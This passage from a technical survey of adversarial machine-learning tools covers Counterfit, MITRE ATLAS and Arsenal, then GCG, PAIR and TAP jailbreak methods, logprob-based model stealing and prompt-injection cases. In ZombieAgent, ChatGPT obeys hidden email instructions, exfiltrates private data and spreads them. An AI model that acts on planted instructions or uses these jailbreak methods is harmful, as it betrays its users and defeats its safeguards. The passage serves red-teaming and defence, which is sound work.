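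The competition does not show how useful Counterfit was. CUJO AI names only one winner of the bonus prize, Kevin Yin in the malware track. It describes the prize as open to any competitive attack that Counterfit could automate, so an entrant could have qualified without using the tool to find the attack. The scoring also favoured attacks made by hand, because ties went to whoever made fewer queries, whereas a company testing its own classifier can make as many as it likes.

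More than 120 people registered, twice as many as the year before. Of those who answered a survey afterwards, half had a background in information security and 38% in machine learning. Microsoft helped organise another contest in 2022. Its targets were face recognition and phishing detection, according to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022).

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses an evasion competition as one of its case studies and stresses the role of time and expert knowledge. It also reviews all 88 papers on attacks or defences for machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% focused on computer vision and 89% tested only neural networks. Counterfit took most of its attacks from this kind of research, which helps explain why they suited images better than scripts or web pages.

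### Why Microsoft did not extend Counterfit to generative systems

Microsoft formed its AI Red Team in 2018. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, write that it began with ordinary security weaknesses and evasion attacks on classifiers. By 2022 it was also testing generative systems. When Microsoft announced PyRIT in February 2024, it wrote that Counterfit was still useful for traditional models but had not met the team's needs for generative ones. It described three differences:

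- Testers have to look for harmful content, such as unfair or invented statements, as well as security failures.
- A generative system may answer the same input differently each time.
- The systems vary widely in design, from standalone chatbots to features inside other products, and may handle text, audio, images or video.

Some of these problems come from Counterfit's code, which Microsoft could have rewritten. Others come from the assumptions about classifiers in the attacks themselves.

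An operator could in principle have wrapped a chatbot as a Counterfit target. The prediction function would send the chatbot a prompt, pass the reply to a classifier, and return the classifier's scores for "harmful" and "harmless". Counterfit could then treat the chatbot much as it treated Husky AI. Pearce said in 2021 that his team had already used the tool on language models and had made some of them produce racist text. He also mentioned extracting personal information from models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. He did not say whether a published attack found the right inputs or whether Counterfit mainly helped him send and record his own.

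The attacks would have been the larger obstacle. TextFooler could replace words in a refused prompt with near-synonyms until the chatbot complied. But its constraints keep the new prompt close to the old one, so it could not produce a role-play or encode the request. It would also rely on the second classifier for the hardest decision, whether a reply is harmful. Testing for harmful content is therefore difficult mainly because of the classifier assumptions.

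Counterfit included two TextAttack attacks for translation models, Seq2Sick and Morpheus. Instead of labels, they need a reference translation to compare with the model's output. Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct reply to use as the reference, and a reply that differs from the expected one may be just as harmless. The only text target in the repository was the film review classifier.

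More code can solve only part of the problem of varying answers. TextFooler tries different words and keeps those that lower the score for the correct label. If the chatbot's replies vary, a score may fall by chance and the attack may keep a useless word. An operator could have the prediction function send each prompt ten times and average the scores, though this would take ten times as many queries. Even then, the assumption that an input either fools the model or does not would no longer hold, since a prompt might succeed three times in ten.

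Supporting a variety of designs also mostly requires more code. Counterfit could already reach models in the cloud, on a company's own servers or on a device, and a new application would need a new wrapper. Conversation is harder to add because the attacks from ART and TextAttack alter one input at a time, whereas a person testing a chatbot can respond to a refusal and try again. PyRIT stores the conversation so that its next message can depend on the last reply.

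In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) write only that Counterfit and similar tools "lack support for attacks on the next generation of GenAI models", which does not separate the two kinds of problem. A team adapting Counterfit to these models would have had to replace the attacks, the success test and the way it handled replies, leaving little to extend.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the old attacks would have helped. In their experience, basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, or better, and most commercial systems do not give outsiders the access that gradients require. They support this with case studies rather than a measured comparison. They advise trying simple methods first and attacking the whole system. Kaspersky had reached much the same conclusion about classifiers in 2021, so this weakness in Counterfit's approach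 did not begin with chatbots.

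## MITRE's threat matrix and the Arsenal plug-in

Counterfit attacked one model at a time, whereas an intruder in a company's network usually has to get past several systems. MITRE's ATT&CK was already widely used to describe such intrusions. In 2020, MITRE worked with Microsoft to extend the idea to machine learning, producing a catalogue of attacks now called ATLAS. In 2023 they added Arsenal, a tool for carrying out some of these attacks.

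### Tactics, techniques and procedures

ATT&CK is a public knowledge base of what attackers have done in real intrusions, and MITRE (2026) calls it a "common language" for defenders. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as getting into a network (initial access) or keeping that access after a restart (persistence). A technique is a way of achieving it, such as phishing. A procedure is how an attacker used the technique in a particular case, such as emailing an accounts department a fake invoice that links to a fake login page. ATT&CK presents these in a table, or matrix, with tactics as the column headings and techniques listed underneath.

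Security staff think of an attack as a series of steps because an intruder rarely gets what they want in one step, and a defender may be able to stop them at any point. Someone in accounts might report a fake invoice, or the network might block a login from an unfamiliar country. Researchers who build attack libraries usually assume the attacker can already reach the model, and they stop when the model gives a wrong answer. A security analyst also wants to know how the attacker reached the model and what they gained from the wrong answer.

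### From the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix to ATLAS

On 22 October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a version of ATT&CK's table for attacks on machine learning. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explains that the matrix kept ATT&CK's structure so that analysts would not have to learn a new one. Of the 28 businesses Microsoft had surveyed, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Security analysts generally considered the risk a future concern.

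MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) lists among its contributors Nicolas Papernot of CleverHans; Pin-Yu Chen, who had helped to design the ZOO attack; and Will Pearce, who wrote Counterfit. The matrix included both techniques specific to machine learning, shown in orange, and techniques from ATT&CK, shown in white, because attackers might use either kind or combine them. It covered only known attacks, and did not rank them by risk or prescribe defences.

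In June 2021 MITRE launched a website for the matrix under its present name, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). MITRE's release notes, *June 2021* (2021), list 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics came from ATT&CK, and MITRE added model access and attack staging. Model access ranges from using a product that contains a model to knowing the model's internals. Attack staging includes training a substitute model and making adversarial examples, so this one tactic covers most of what CleverHans, Foolbox and ART do.

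The case studies break each attack into steps and give every step a tactic and a technique. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), fooling a model is a technique with the number AML.T0015, and it can serve different tactics:

| What the attackers fooled | Tactic |
|---|---|
| A detector of malware's network traffic, in a test by Palo Alto Networks | Defence evasion: avoiding detection |
| A tax office's facial recognition service | Initial access: getting into the system |
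| The spam filter that Pearce and his colleagues copied | Impact: achieving the final aim |

An attack library would record the same result in all three cases, a wrong output.

A Microsoft red-team exercise from 2020 shows how ordinary intrusion can help an attack on a model. The team gathered information about a model behind an internal Azure service, got into the network with a valid account, and copied the model file and its training data. This turned their black-box access into white-box access. They used the stolen model to make adversarial examples offline, then sent these to the live service through an exposed API. ATLAS covers attacks like this one, in which the attacker gains better access along the way, whereas attack libraries treat access as a fixed condition of an experiment.

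MITRE's *Case Studies Page* presented the early cases as evidence that attacks had moved from academic settings into the wild, but MITRE now labels only four of the first 13 as incidents and the other nine as exercises by researchers or red teams. One of the four incidents involved no adversarial machine learning. A misconfigured server let an outside researcher register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The repository contained keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples.

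### The tax fraud

Another of the four incidents was a fraud that began in 2018 against a tax office in Shanghai. ATLAS attributes it to two people, who got past the office's facial recognition check by posing as others and then sent invoices from a fake company. It divides the attack into eight steps:

| Step | What the attackers did | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bought personal details and high-definition photographs of faces on an online black market | Reconnaissance |
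| 2 | Registered accounts in the tax system with the victims' details | Resource development |
| 3 | Bought customised, low-end mobile phones | Resource development |
| 4 | Obtained modified Android software and a virtual camera app | Resource development |
| 5 | Obtained software that turns a photograph into a video, with effects such as blinking | Resource development |
| 6 | Used the virtual camera to show the video to the facial recognition service | Model access |
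| 7 | Passed the check and impersonated the victim | Initial access |
| 8 | Sent invoices to supposed clients | Impact |

Only steps 6 and 7 involve the model directly. The attackers needed neither gradients nor a long series of queries. Their video showed the victim's face, so it was not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The system wrongly accepted it as live video of a person in front of the phone.

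Counterfit could have tested whether small changes to a photograph fooled the face classifier, but a classifier that passed this test might still have accepted the video. Checking that the pictures came from the phone's own camera would have been more useful. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* describes a later case study in which the attacker also uses software to replace the live camera feed.

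The amount of money involved is less clear. A fact sheet from MITRE (2023) gives "losses of over $77 million", while the ATLAS entry puts the amount the pair collected at $77 million. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* instead reports US$76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices, which may differ from what the fraudsters received or what the tax authority lost.

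### How Arsenal runs an attack

ATLAS describes attacks but does not run them. For ordinary intrusions, MITRE already had CALDERA, which imitates an attacker automatically so that an organisation can test whether its defences detect the attack. CALDERA's agents, which are unrelated to AI agents, are small programs that run on the computers under test. They take instructions from a central server and report back to it. An ability is the code for one action, and an adversary profile is a set of abilities that imitates a particular kind of attacker.

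The Arsenal plug-in added abilities for machine learning. At its launch in March 2023, Charles Clancy of MITRE said that other automated tools were better suited to studying weaknesses within one system than the threats that system would face in a company's network. Arsenal still uses the older tools, calling Counterfit, which in turn calls ART, TextAttack or AugLy.

The abilities in the *Arsenal* documentation can form a sequence like this:

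1. CALDERA lists a computer's network addresses and the services running on it.
2. It searches for TorchServe, a program that makes models available over a network, and records where it is running and which model files it is serving.
3. It gains access to the address at which the model accepts inputs and returns predictions. CALDERA stores this address as a "fact" for later steps to use.
4. Arsenal puts the stored address into a Counterfit target, the kind of wrapper that Rehberger had to fill in by hand for Husky AI.
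5. Counterfit runs an attack against the target.

The first three steps are ordinary network exploration, adapted to look for one kind of server. Only the last two use adversarial machine learning tools. Arsenal also came with software for setting up vulnerable servers and data stores, so staff could practise without attacking a real system.

### How much an Arsenal user needed to know

MITRE promised that Arsenal users would not need a deep background in machine learning. That promise is most convincing for the early steps, because CALDERA finds the model and passes along its address. But the address doesn't include the model's input format or the meaning of its labels, which Rehberger knew only because he had built Husky AI. If an attack on an unfamiliar model failed, the user might not know whether the model was robust or the data was in the wrong format.

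Installation was also awkward. According to its repository, *Arsenal* requires one of two versions of the Ubuntu operating system, from 2018 and 2020. It also requires Counterfit and a recent enough copy of Stockpile, CALDERA's main collection of techniques. Users have to add Arsenal to the standard CALDERA installation themselves. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning, but it makes the tool less convenient than users might expect from the announcement.

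The repository lists only three adversary profiles:

- "Tensormancer" finds a model made with Google's TensorFlow software and prepares an image for it to classify.
- A second profile finds a model file and copies it out of the network.
- A third finds a model or a service that runs one, and attacks it with Counterfit.

Only the third tries to make a model give wrong answers. A network that used neither TensorFlow nor TorchServe would need new abilities.

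MITRE acknowledged at the launch that there were few profiles and planned to add more as researchers documented new attacks. ATLAS had much more material than Arsenal used, with 15 case studies already by the release that MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) describes. But software cannot easily imitate every step in the case studies. For example, it could test whether a tax office's system accepts a virtual camera, but not whether a criminal can buy photographs on the black market.

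### Language models, agents and the end of Arsenal's development

Work on Arsenal seems to have stopped within months. The *mitre-atlas/arsenal* record in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that as of November 2024 the code had last been changed on 7 August 2023. The repository's list of abilities still dates from June 2023 and includes none for language models. CALDERA's developers at MITRE later listed Arsenal among the plug-ins they did not maintain.

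In November 2023, MITRE (2023) and Microsoft added attacks on generative AI to ATLAS, along with three new case studies: the ChatGPT plug-in leak, PoisonGPT and MathGPT. For PoisonGPT, researchers altered a language model so that it gave false facts, then uploaded it to a public site where others could download it. The MathGPT application used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer mathematics questions. An attacker could use prompt injection to get the application's GPT-3 API key and run up charges on its account.

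MITRE next covered agents, which can use tools and take actions as well as reply. Its *Updates* (2025) lists 15 new techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE developed with the security company Zenity, most of them about agents. In one, an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory, and in another, the attacker uses an agent's own tools to send data out. The September 2025 version had 66 techniques, more than twice as many as in 2021.

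MITRE also began to label each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. The labels make it easier to tell exercises from incidents, which the early case studies had not clearly separated. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, written by MITRE staff (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), reports a move to monthly releases, with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies.

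One of the newer case studies, ZombieAgent, shows why the old tactics apply to agents. Researchers at the security company Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. When the user asked for help with the inbox, ChatGPT read the email and followed the instructions, collecting private information and sending it out by opening web addresses the researchers had prepared. The instructions could also alter ChatGPT's memory so that the theft continued in later conversations, and could make ChatGPT email the same instructions to the user's contacts.

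In ATT&CK's terms, these steps are roughly initial access, collection, exfiltration (sending stolen data out), persistence and spreading to other systems. An attacker has little use for most of them against a standalone chatbot, but an agent has accounts, a memory and connections to other systems, much like a computer on a company network. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in the same way to find the techniques that attackers depend on most.

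Microsoft's red team labels findings from its language model tests with ATLAS technique numbers, as in the case studies by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* page matches the scanner's tests to ATLAS tactics and marks any tactic without a direct test as a gap. In *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, Wilson (2025) tested one of the defences in ATLAS against prompt injection. MITRE has also added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, according to its *Updates* (2026) for October.

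The ATLAS vocabulary therefore lasted much better than the Arsenal plug-in. One likely reason is that a catalogue is easier to update. To cover a new attack on a chatbot, ATLAS needs only a description and perhaps a new technique number, but Arsenal would have needed new code, and Counterfit had no suitable attacks for it to call.

MITRE is still working on automating these attacks. Cunningham and Dotter describe new code that imitates prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and lets testers choose which model to use. They plan to use new plug-ins to connect it to CALDERA, which MITRE (2026) is handing over to the Apache Software Foundation's incubator for new projects.

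## Attacking a language model through text alone

Most of the attacks available through Counterfit and Arsenal change the input in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly lighter. A language model's input consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies partway between "open" and "unlock". An attacker has to replace a whole token at a time, and the effect is hard to predict. Trying every combination is impossible because 20 added tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10⁹⁰ different sequences.

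The output is also harder to target. A classifier has a fixed set of scores, and the attacker tries to raise or lower one of them. A chatbot could comply with a request in thousands of wordings, so no single reply defines success. Most commercial services also return only the text, so an attacker may see much the same refusal after every change to the prompt.

### How much providers reveal about token probabilities

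A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, as logarithms called logprobs.

Logprobs help an attacker in the same way as a classifier's scores. Suppose he wants a reply to begin with "Sure". He changes the prompt and the chatbot still refuses, but the probability of "Sure" as the first token has risen from 1% to 4%, so he keeps the change. Without logprobs, he would have seen two refusals and learned almost nothing. The most effective method of its kind, according to *REPRO* (2026), is a random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues that relies on logprobs. The search also needs a handwritten template for each model and up to 10,000 queries per request.

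OpenAI restricted this information in 2024 for a different reason. Its service had a setting called logit bias, which makes a chosen token more or less likely. A user could raise the bias on an unlikely token to push it into the list of top tokens and read its probability. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) used this method to copy part of a model. After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the reported probabilities.

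That made the theft more expensive but did not prevent it. If a service returns only the top-scoring token, a user can still search for the bias that makes it return a different one. If the service doesn't return "Sure" with a bias of 5 but does with a bias of 6, the original score for "Sure" was between 5 and 6 points below the top score. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) found that the more effective protections tended to block legitimate uses or cost a lot to build, and argued that providers did not need to change their practice.

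OpenAI has since tightened some limits and loosened others. A developer in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* said that no reasoning model (one that works through a problem before it answers) had offered logprobs since o1-preview. In August 2025, Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud service also listed logprobs and logit bias as unsupported on these models.

Logprobs then came back for some models. GPT-5.4 supports them only with reasoning effort set to "none", according to an OpenAI rule quoted in a code change on GitHub. That setting is the default, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. Users who tested this in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could get the probability of the token the model had chosen, but requests for two or more alternatives often caused a server error. GPT-6 and later models do not support logprobs, according to the documentation for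 AI SDK, a developer toolkit. On Google's forum, a user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reported that the Gemini service rejected logprobs requests for seemingly every model he tried.

The 2024 change followed a security report, but the later ones may have had little to do with attackers, since reasoning models also lost harmless settings such as temperature, which controls how much replies vary. An attack that depends on logprobs no longer works directly on OpenAI's newest models.

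### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

One family of gradient attacks carried over to language models, starting from HotFlip, a 2017 method that TextAttack included for text classifiers. HotFlip represents each token as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. It then calculates a gradient for every entry in the row, including the zeros. Each gradient estimates how the model's error would change if the 1 moved to that entry, which would mean replacing the token with another. Like other gradient attacks, HotFlip requires access to the model's weights.

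*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) built on this idea to make jailbreaks. Its method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix of about 20 tokens. Because many replies are possible, GCG targets only the opening words, such as "Sure, here is how to break into a house". A model that has begun this way will probably continue. The opening repeats the request because a suffix chosen only to produce "Sure" might do so by changing the request, for example to one for a joke.

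The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen opening, y₁ to y_H, given the prompt x:

L(x) = −log [ p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_H₋₁) ]

Take an opening of three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.072, and the loss is 2.63. If a new suffix raises the first probability to 0.4, the product becomes 0.288 and the loss falls to 1.24. GCG looks for such improvements as follows:

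1. Start with a meaningless suffix.
2. For each position in it, use the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacement tokens.
3. Choose 512 of these replacements at random, each changing one token.
4. Run the model on all 512 versions and calculate the real loss.
5. Keep the version with the lowest loss and return to step 2. Zou and colleagues repeated this 500 times.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one. In this invented example, the current loss is 2.0:

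| Replacement | Loss predicted from the gradient | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Token B | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Token C | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Token A looks best but would make the attack worse, so GCG keeps token B. These checks take up most of the computation, because testing 512 versions in each of 500 rounds means running the model 256,000 times for one suffix.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost identically but chose one position in advance at each step. Letting the search change any position, as GCG does, raised the success rate from 3% to 57% when the aim was to make Meta's Llama 2 produce an exact harmful sentence. GCG also got Vicuna to give harmful replies to 99 of 100 requests, though that chatbot had resisted Carlini and colleagues' text attacks more than 90% of the time.

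GCG can also make one suffix for many requests by adding up their losses. Zou and colleagues started with a single request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. A suffix made from 25 requests to Llama 2 also worked on 84% of 100 new requests.

### Whether the suffixes work on other models

An attacker cannot run GCG on a model whose weights are secret, but can make a suffix on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and try it elsewhere. This is the transfer attack that researchers had used on image classifiers. Zou and colleagues made suffixes on Vicuna and a similar model, Guanaco, and tried 388 requests on commercial chatbots:

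| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The highest figures count a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, and for PaLM 2 the team also allowed eight replies to each prompt. No single suffix in the table worked on more than about a third of requests to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues suggested that transfer to OpenAI's models was strong because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. They also found that running GCG for too long could make a suffix fit the models it was developed on too closely and transfer less well.

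A later paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024), reproduced the GPT-3.5 result but found little transfer to GPT-4. The suffixes did not transfer to models trained on people's preferences between replies, such as Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Suffixes made on the smaller Llama 2 did not work even on the larger one. The paper concludes that its results refute claims of reliable universal transfer, but it does not rule out the existence of suffixes that transfer this way.

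In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) found that 57% of suffixes that had worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5, but only 4% worked on GPT-4. Their test was harder because they made each suffix for one request on one model and used a newer GPT-4, released after Zou and colleagues had warned OpenAI about the attack.

Suffixes also vary widely in how well they transfer to other requests and models. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than 1,000 suffixes, each made for a single request to Gemma 2. Most worked on over 2% of the other harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen, which is less strictly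 trained, than Qwen suffixes did to Llama 3.2. A tester who tries one suffix on one model therefore learns very little about how that suffix works elsewhere or how that model responds to other suffixes.

### Replaying prompts and rewriting them

For an attacker who cannot see a model's weights or probabilities, the easiest approach is to send prompts that have worked before. Jailbreak Chat, a website that has since closed, collected templates with a gap for the user's request. Chao and colleagues tested ten of its most successful templates, which worked on average on 56% of requests to Vicuna but only 3% of requests to GPT-4. Reusing a template takes one query per attempt, but it cannot find new attacks, and a provider can train its model to refuse well-known templates.

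Chao and colleagues' own method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), gives the job of writing prompts to a second language model, the attacker model:

1. The attacker model receives the harmful request, examples of persuasive tactics such as role-play, and instructions to write a prompt.
2. The target replies to this prompt.
3. A judge, also a model, decides whether the reply is a jailbreak.
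4. If not, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and writes an improved prompt.

The team ran 30 such conversations for each request, with up to three attempts in each, so a request took at most 90 queries. The table gives results for 100 requests, and its query figures are averages over successful attacks only.

| Target | PAIR success rate | PAIR queries per success | Average success of ten templates |
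|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 3% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 | 0% |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – | 0% |

Counting only successful attempts understates how many queries PAIR needed per jailbreak. Against GPT-4, its 48 successes took about 1,140 queries, and its 52 failures took another 4,680, at 90 queries each. Including the failures, PAIR used about 120 queries per jailbreak. The same calculation gives about 2,200 for Llama 2.

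PAIR used far fewer queries than GCG, which ran the model 256,000 times per request and succeeded on 56% of requests to Vicuna. The comparison is slightly unfair to GCG, because its queries go to the attacker's own copy of the model, where no provider can notice or block them. PAIR's success rates may be too low, because Chao and colleagues chose a judge that raised few false alarms but missed 47% of real jailbreaks when tested against human experts.

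*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra et al., 2023) added two steps to PAIR. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes several versions of each prompt, and an evaluator model discards those unlikely to work before they reach the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies, and TAP continues from the prompts with the highest scores. These scores replace the missing probabilities because they can show which of two failed attempts came closer to working.

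TAP succeeded on 90% of requests against GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for PAIR. Its success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% when it was limited to one version of each prompt. It needed nearly twice as many queries without the discarding step. These query counts exclude queries to the attacker and evaluator models.

Both garak and PyRIT offer all three kinds of attack:

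| Attack | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Known prompts | DAN prompts and ready-made GCG suffixes | Templates, including some from Jailbreak Chat |
| Gradient search | Can make new suffixes with GCG | Includes GCG |
| Second model | A model trained on conversations in which other models failed | PAIR, TAP and others |

Derczynski and colleagues recommend making new GCG suffixes if a well-protected model resists the ready-made ones. Citing Zou and colleagues, they describe such attacks as "highly transferable", which is too strong given the later tests. If a ready-made suffix fails, that shows only that an attack built for another model did not transfer.

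Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried PyRIT's attacker model on Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password. With GPT-4o writing the prompts, PyRIT got the passwords for the first four of ten levels.

### The argument that attackers do not need gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2022 that research on gradient attacks had drifted away from what real attackers do. Part of their evidence came from a company's phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector sent human analysts 9,174 pages that it could not classify with confidence. The researchers looked through 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, then worked out what had made each one hard to classify.

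The methods were simple, and none required computing a gradient. Twenty-five pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped it or other parts of the page, and 16 left the name out. Some pages used more than one method. Phishers had used similar methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues could not rule out that some pages came from gradient attacks, because the only certain way to find out would be to ask the attackers. Their sample also included only pages that left the detector uncertain, so the analysts would never have seen an adversarial example that made the detector confident the page was safe.

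They also describe how Facebook fights spam. Before its classifiers examine a post, other layers look for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity. The first layer stops anyone who sends many queries in a short time. Blocked spammers usually cannot tell which layer caught them, so they have no score to improve. They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that calculating an adversarial example is cheap compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark.

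*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past an intrusion detector. It cites their paper and does not include a new survey of attacks.

Microsoft's red team drew eight lessons from testing 100 products, the second of which is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". In one case from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a model that accepted images usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the team wrote the same instructions on a picture. In another, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the application write a script to run those functions, and used the script to take private data. A gradient-based attack such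 as GCG could perhaps have helped with one of these steps, but not with planning the sequence.

The red team also noticed that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than GCG suffixes. This is good evidence that ordinary attackers prefer handwritten jailbreaks, though a capable attacker with a working suffix would have little reason to post it.

### Why testers might still use them

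Common attacks are a poor guide to the worst that attackers could do. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future. Many defences for image classifiers, for example, passed the usual tests and then failed against someone who had studied them. A company should look at common attacks when deciding which weakness to fix first, but it also needs to try uncommon ones if it wants to claim that a model is robust.

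Attackers can get the weights of more models than they once could. If a company builds an email assistant on an open-weight model, an attacker can download the same model, use its gradients to craft the attack text, and send that text in a single email. The company would not see a suspicious series of queries.

Developers also have access that outsiders lack, so they can run GCG on their own models even if customers never see a probability. A successful attack would reveal a weakness that an outsider might find another way. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) defends its GCG-style attack similarly. A real attacker might try random changes instead of computing gradients, but the rest of the search could be much the same. In that study, though, the gradient did help find the parts of a file that mattered most.

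### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

For language models, recent experiments suggest that the gradient itself helps less than its supporters expected. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared GCG with TAP on agents that handled simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace messages. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, and software checked whether the agent had carried out the hidden instruction, for example by sending an email. The table shows results for 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, as the target:

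| | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, text made for one task | 23.0% | 44.6% |
| Success rate, text made for many tasks | 24.1% | 45.2% |
| Time to make text for one task | 1.5 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Time to make text for many tasks | 21.9 hours | 2.4 hours |

TAP did better than GCG with less access to the target model, but its attacker model was GPT-5, which is much stronger than the target. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, TAP's success rate when making one text for many tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, below GCG's. GCG also matched or beat TAP on the email and calendar tasks when each method made one text for many tasks.

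The team then replaced GCG's gradient with random choices on two of the four groups of tasks. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the original. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) also reports effective attacks that use neither gradients nor handwritten templates. But the random version of GCG still compares candidates by how probable they make the chosen opening, so it would not work directly on a service that returns only text, without probabilities.

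Using a second model also causes problems. GPT-5-mini often refused to write attacks, and some of its texts included a warning to the target that they were malicious. Hofer and colleagues reduced the refusals by describing the work as a security assessment. The judge was also unreliable, since only 52.3% of the attacks on Qwen3-4B that it marked as successful had worked.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack than Qwen3-4B. TAP's success rate was below 5%, although it succeeded at least once in four runs on 30% of the combinations. False claims of authority, which often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, mostly failed. The successful texts instead fitted in with the user's request. GCG texts made on smaller models succeeded less than 1% of the time against GPT-5. In a separate transfer test, the rate was below 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 7.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 22% to 36%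 for larger models in the Qwen family.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compared gradient attacks with automated search, reinforcement learning and an online competition with over 500 human participants. It calls current gradient attacks "still unreliable", recommends methods that work directly on text, and says people often do better than automated methods when a defence keeps changing.

For a model that returns only text, the best choice is currently a strong attacker model, with skilled people for the targets it cannot break. Researchers have already moved partly in this direction. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) counted eight papers on black-box optimisation and six on gradients among 37 works on prompt injection. A developer who has the model's weights has good reason to run GCG as well, because it sometimes succeeds where TAP fails and produces strings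 that neither a person nor an attacker model would write.

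## How the parts of an attack tool were rearranged

GCG, TAP and a stored list of jailbreaks produce prompts in very different ways, but a tool that runs all three can use the same connection to the target and the same test for success. Modular composition means building each attack from separate parts like these, so that a programmer can replace one and keep the rest.

TextAttack divides an attack into four parts:

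- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded, and scores how close it has come.
- The constraints rule out unacceptable changes to the text.
- The transformation proposes changes, whatever the goal or the constraints.
- The search method chooses which changes to try and which to keep.

Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks this way. Eight of them replace or alter words in order of importance, as TextFooler does, so they can share the code for that search. To use TextFooler against a translation model, a researcher would only have to write a new goal function. Separating the parts also let researchers test TextFooler and GeneticAttack under the same constraints.

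### The parts side by side

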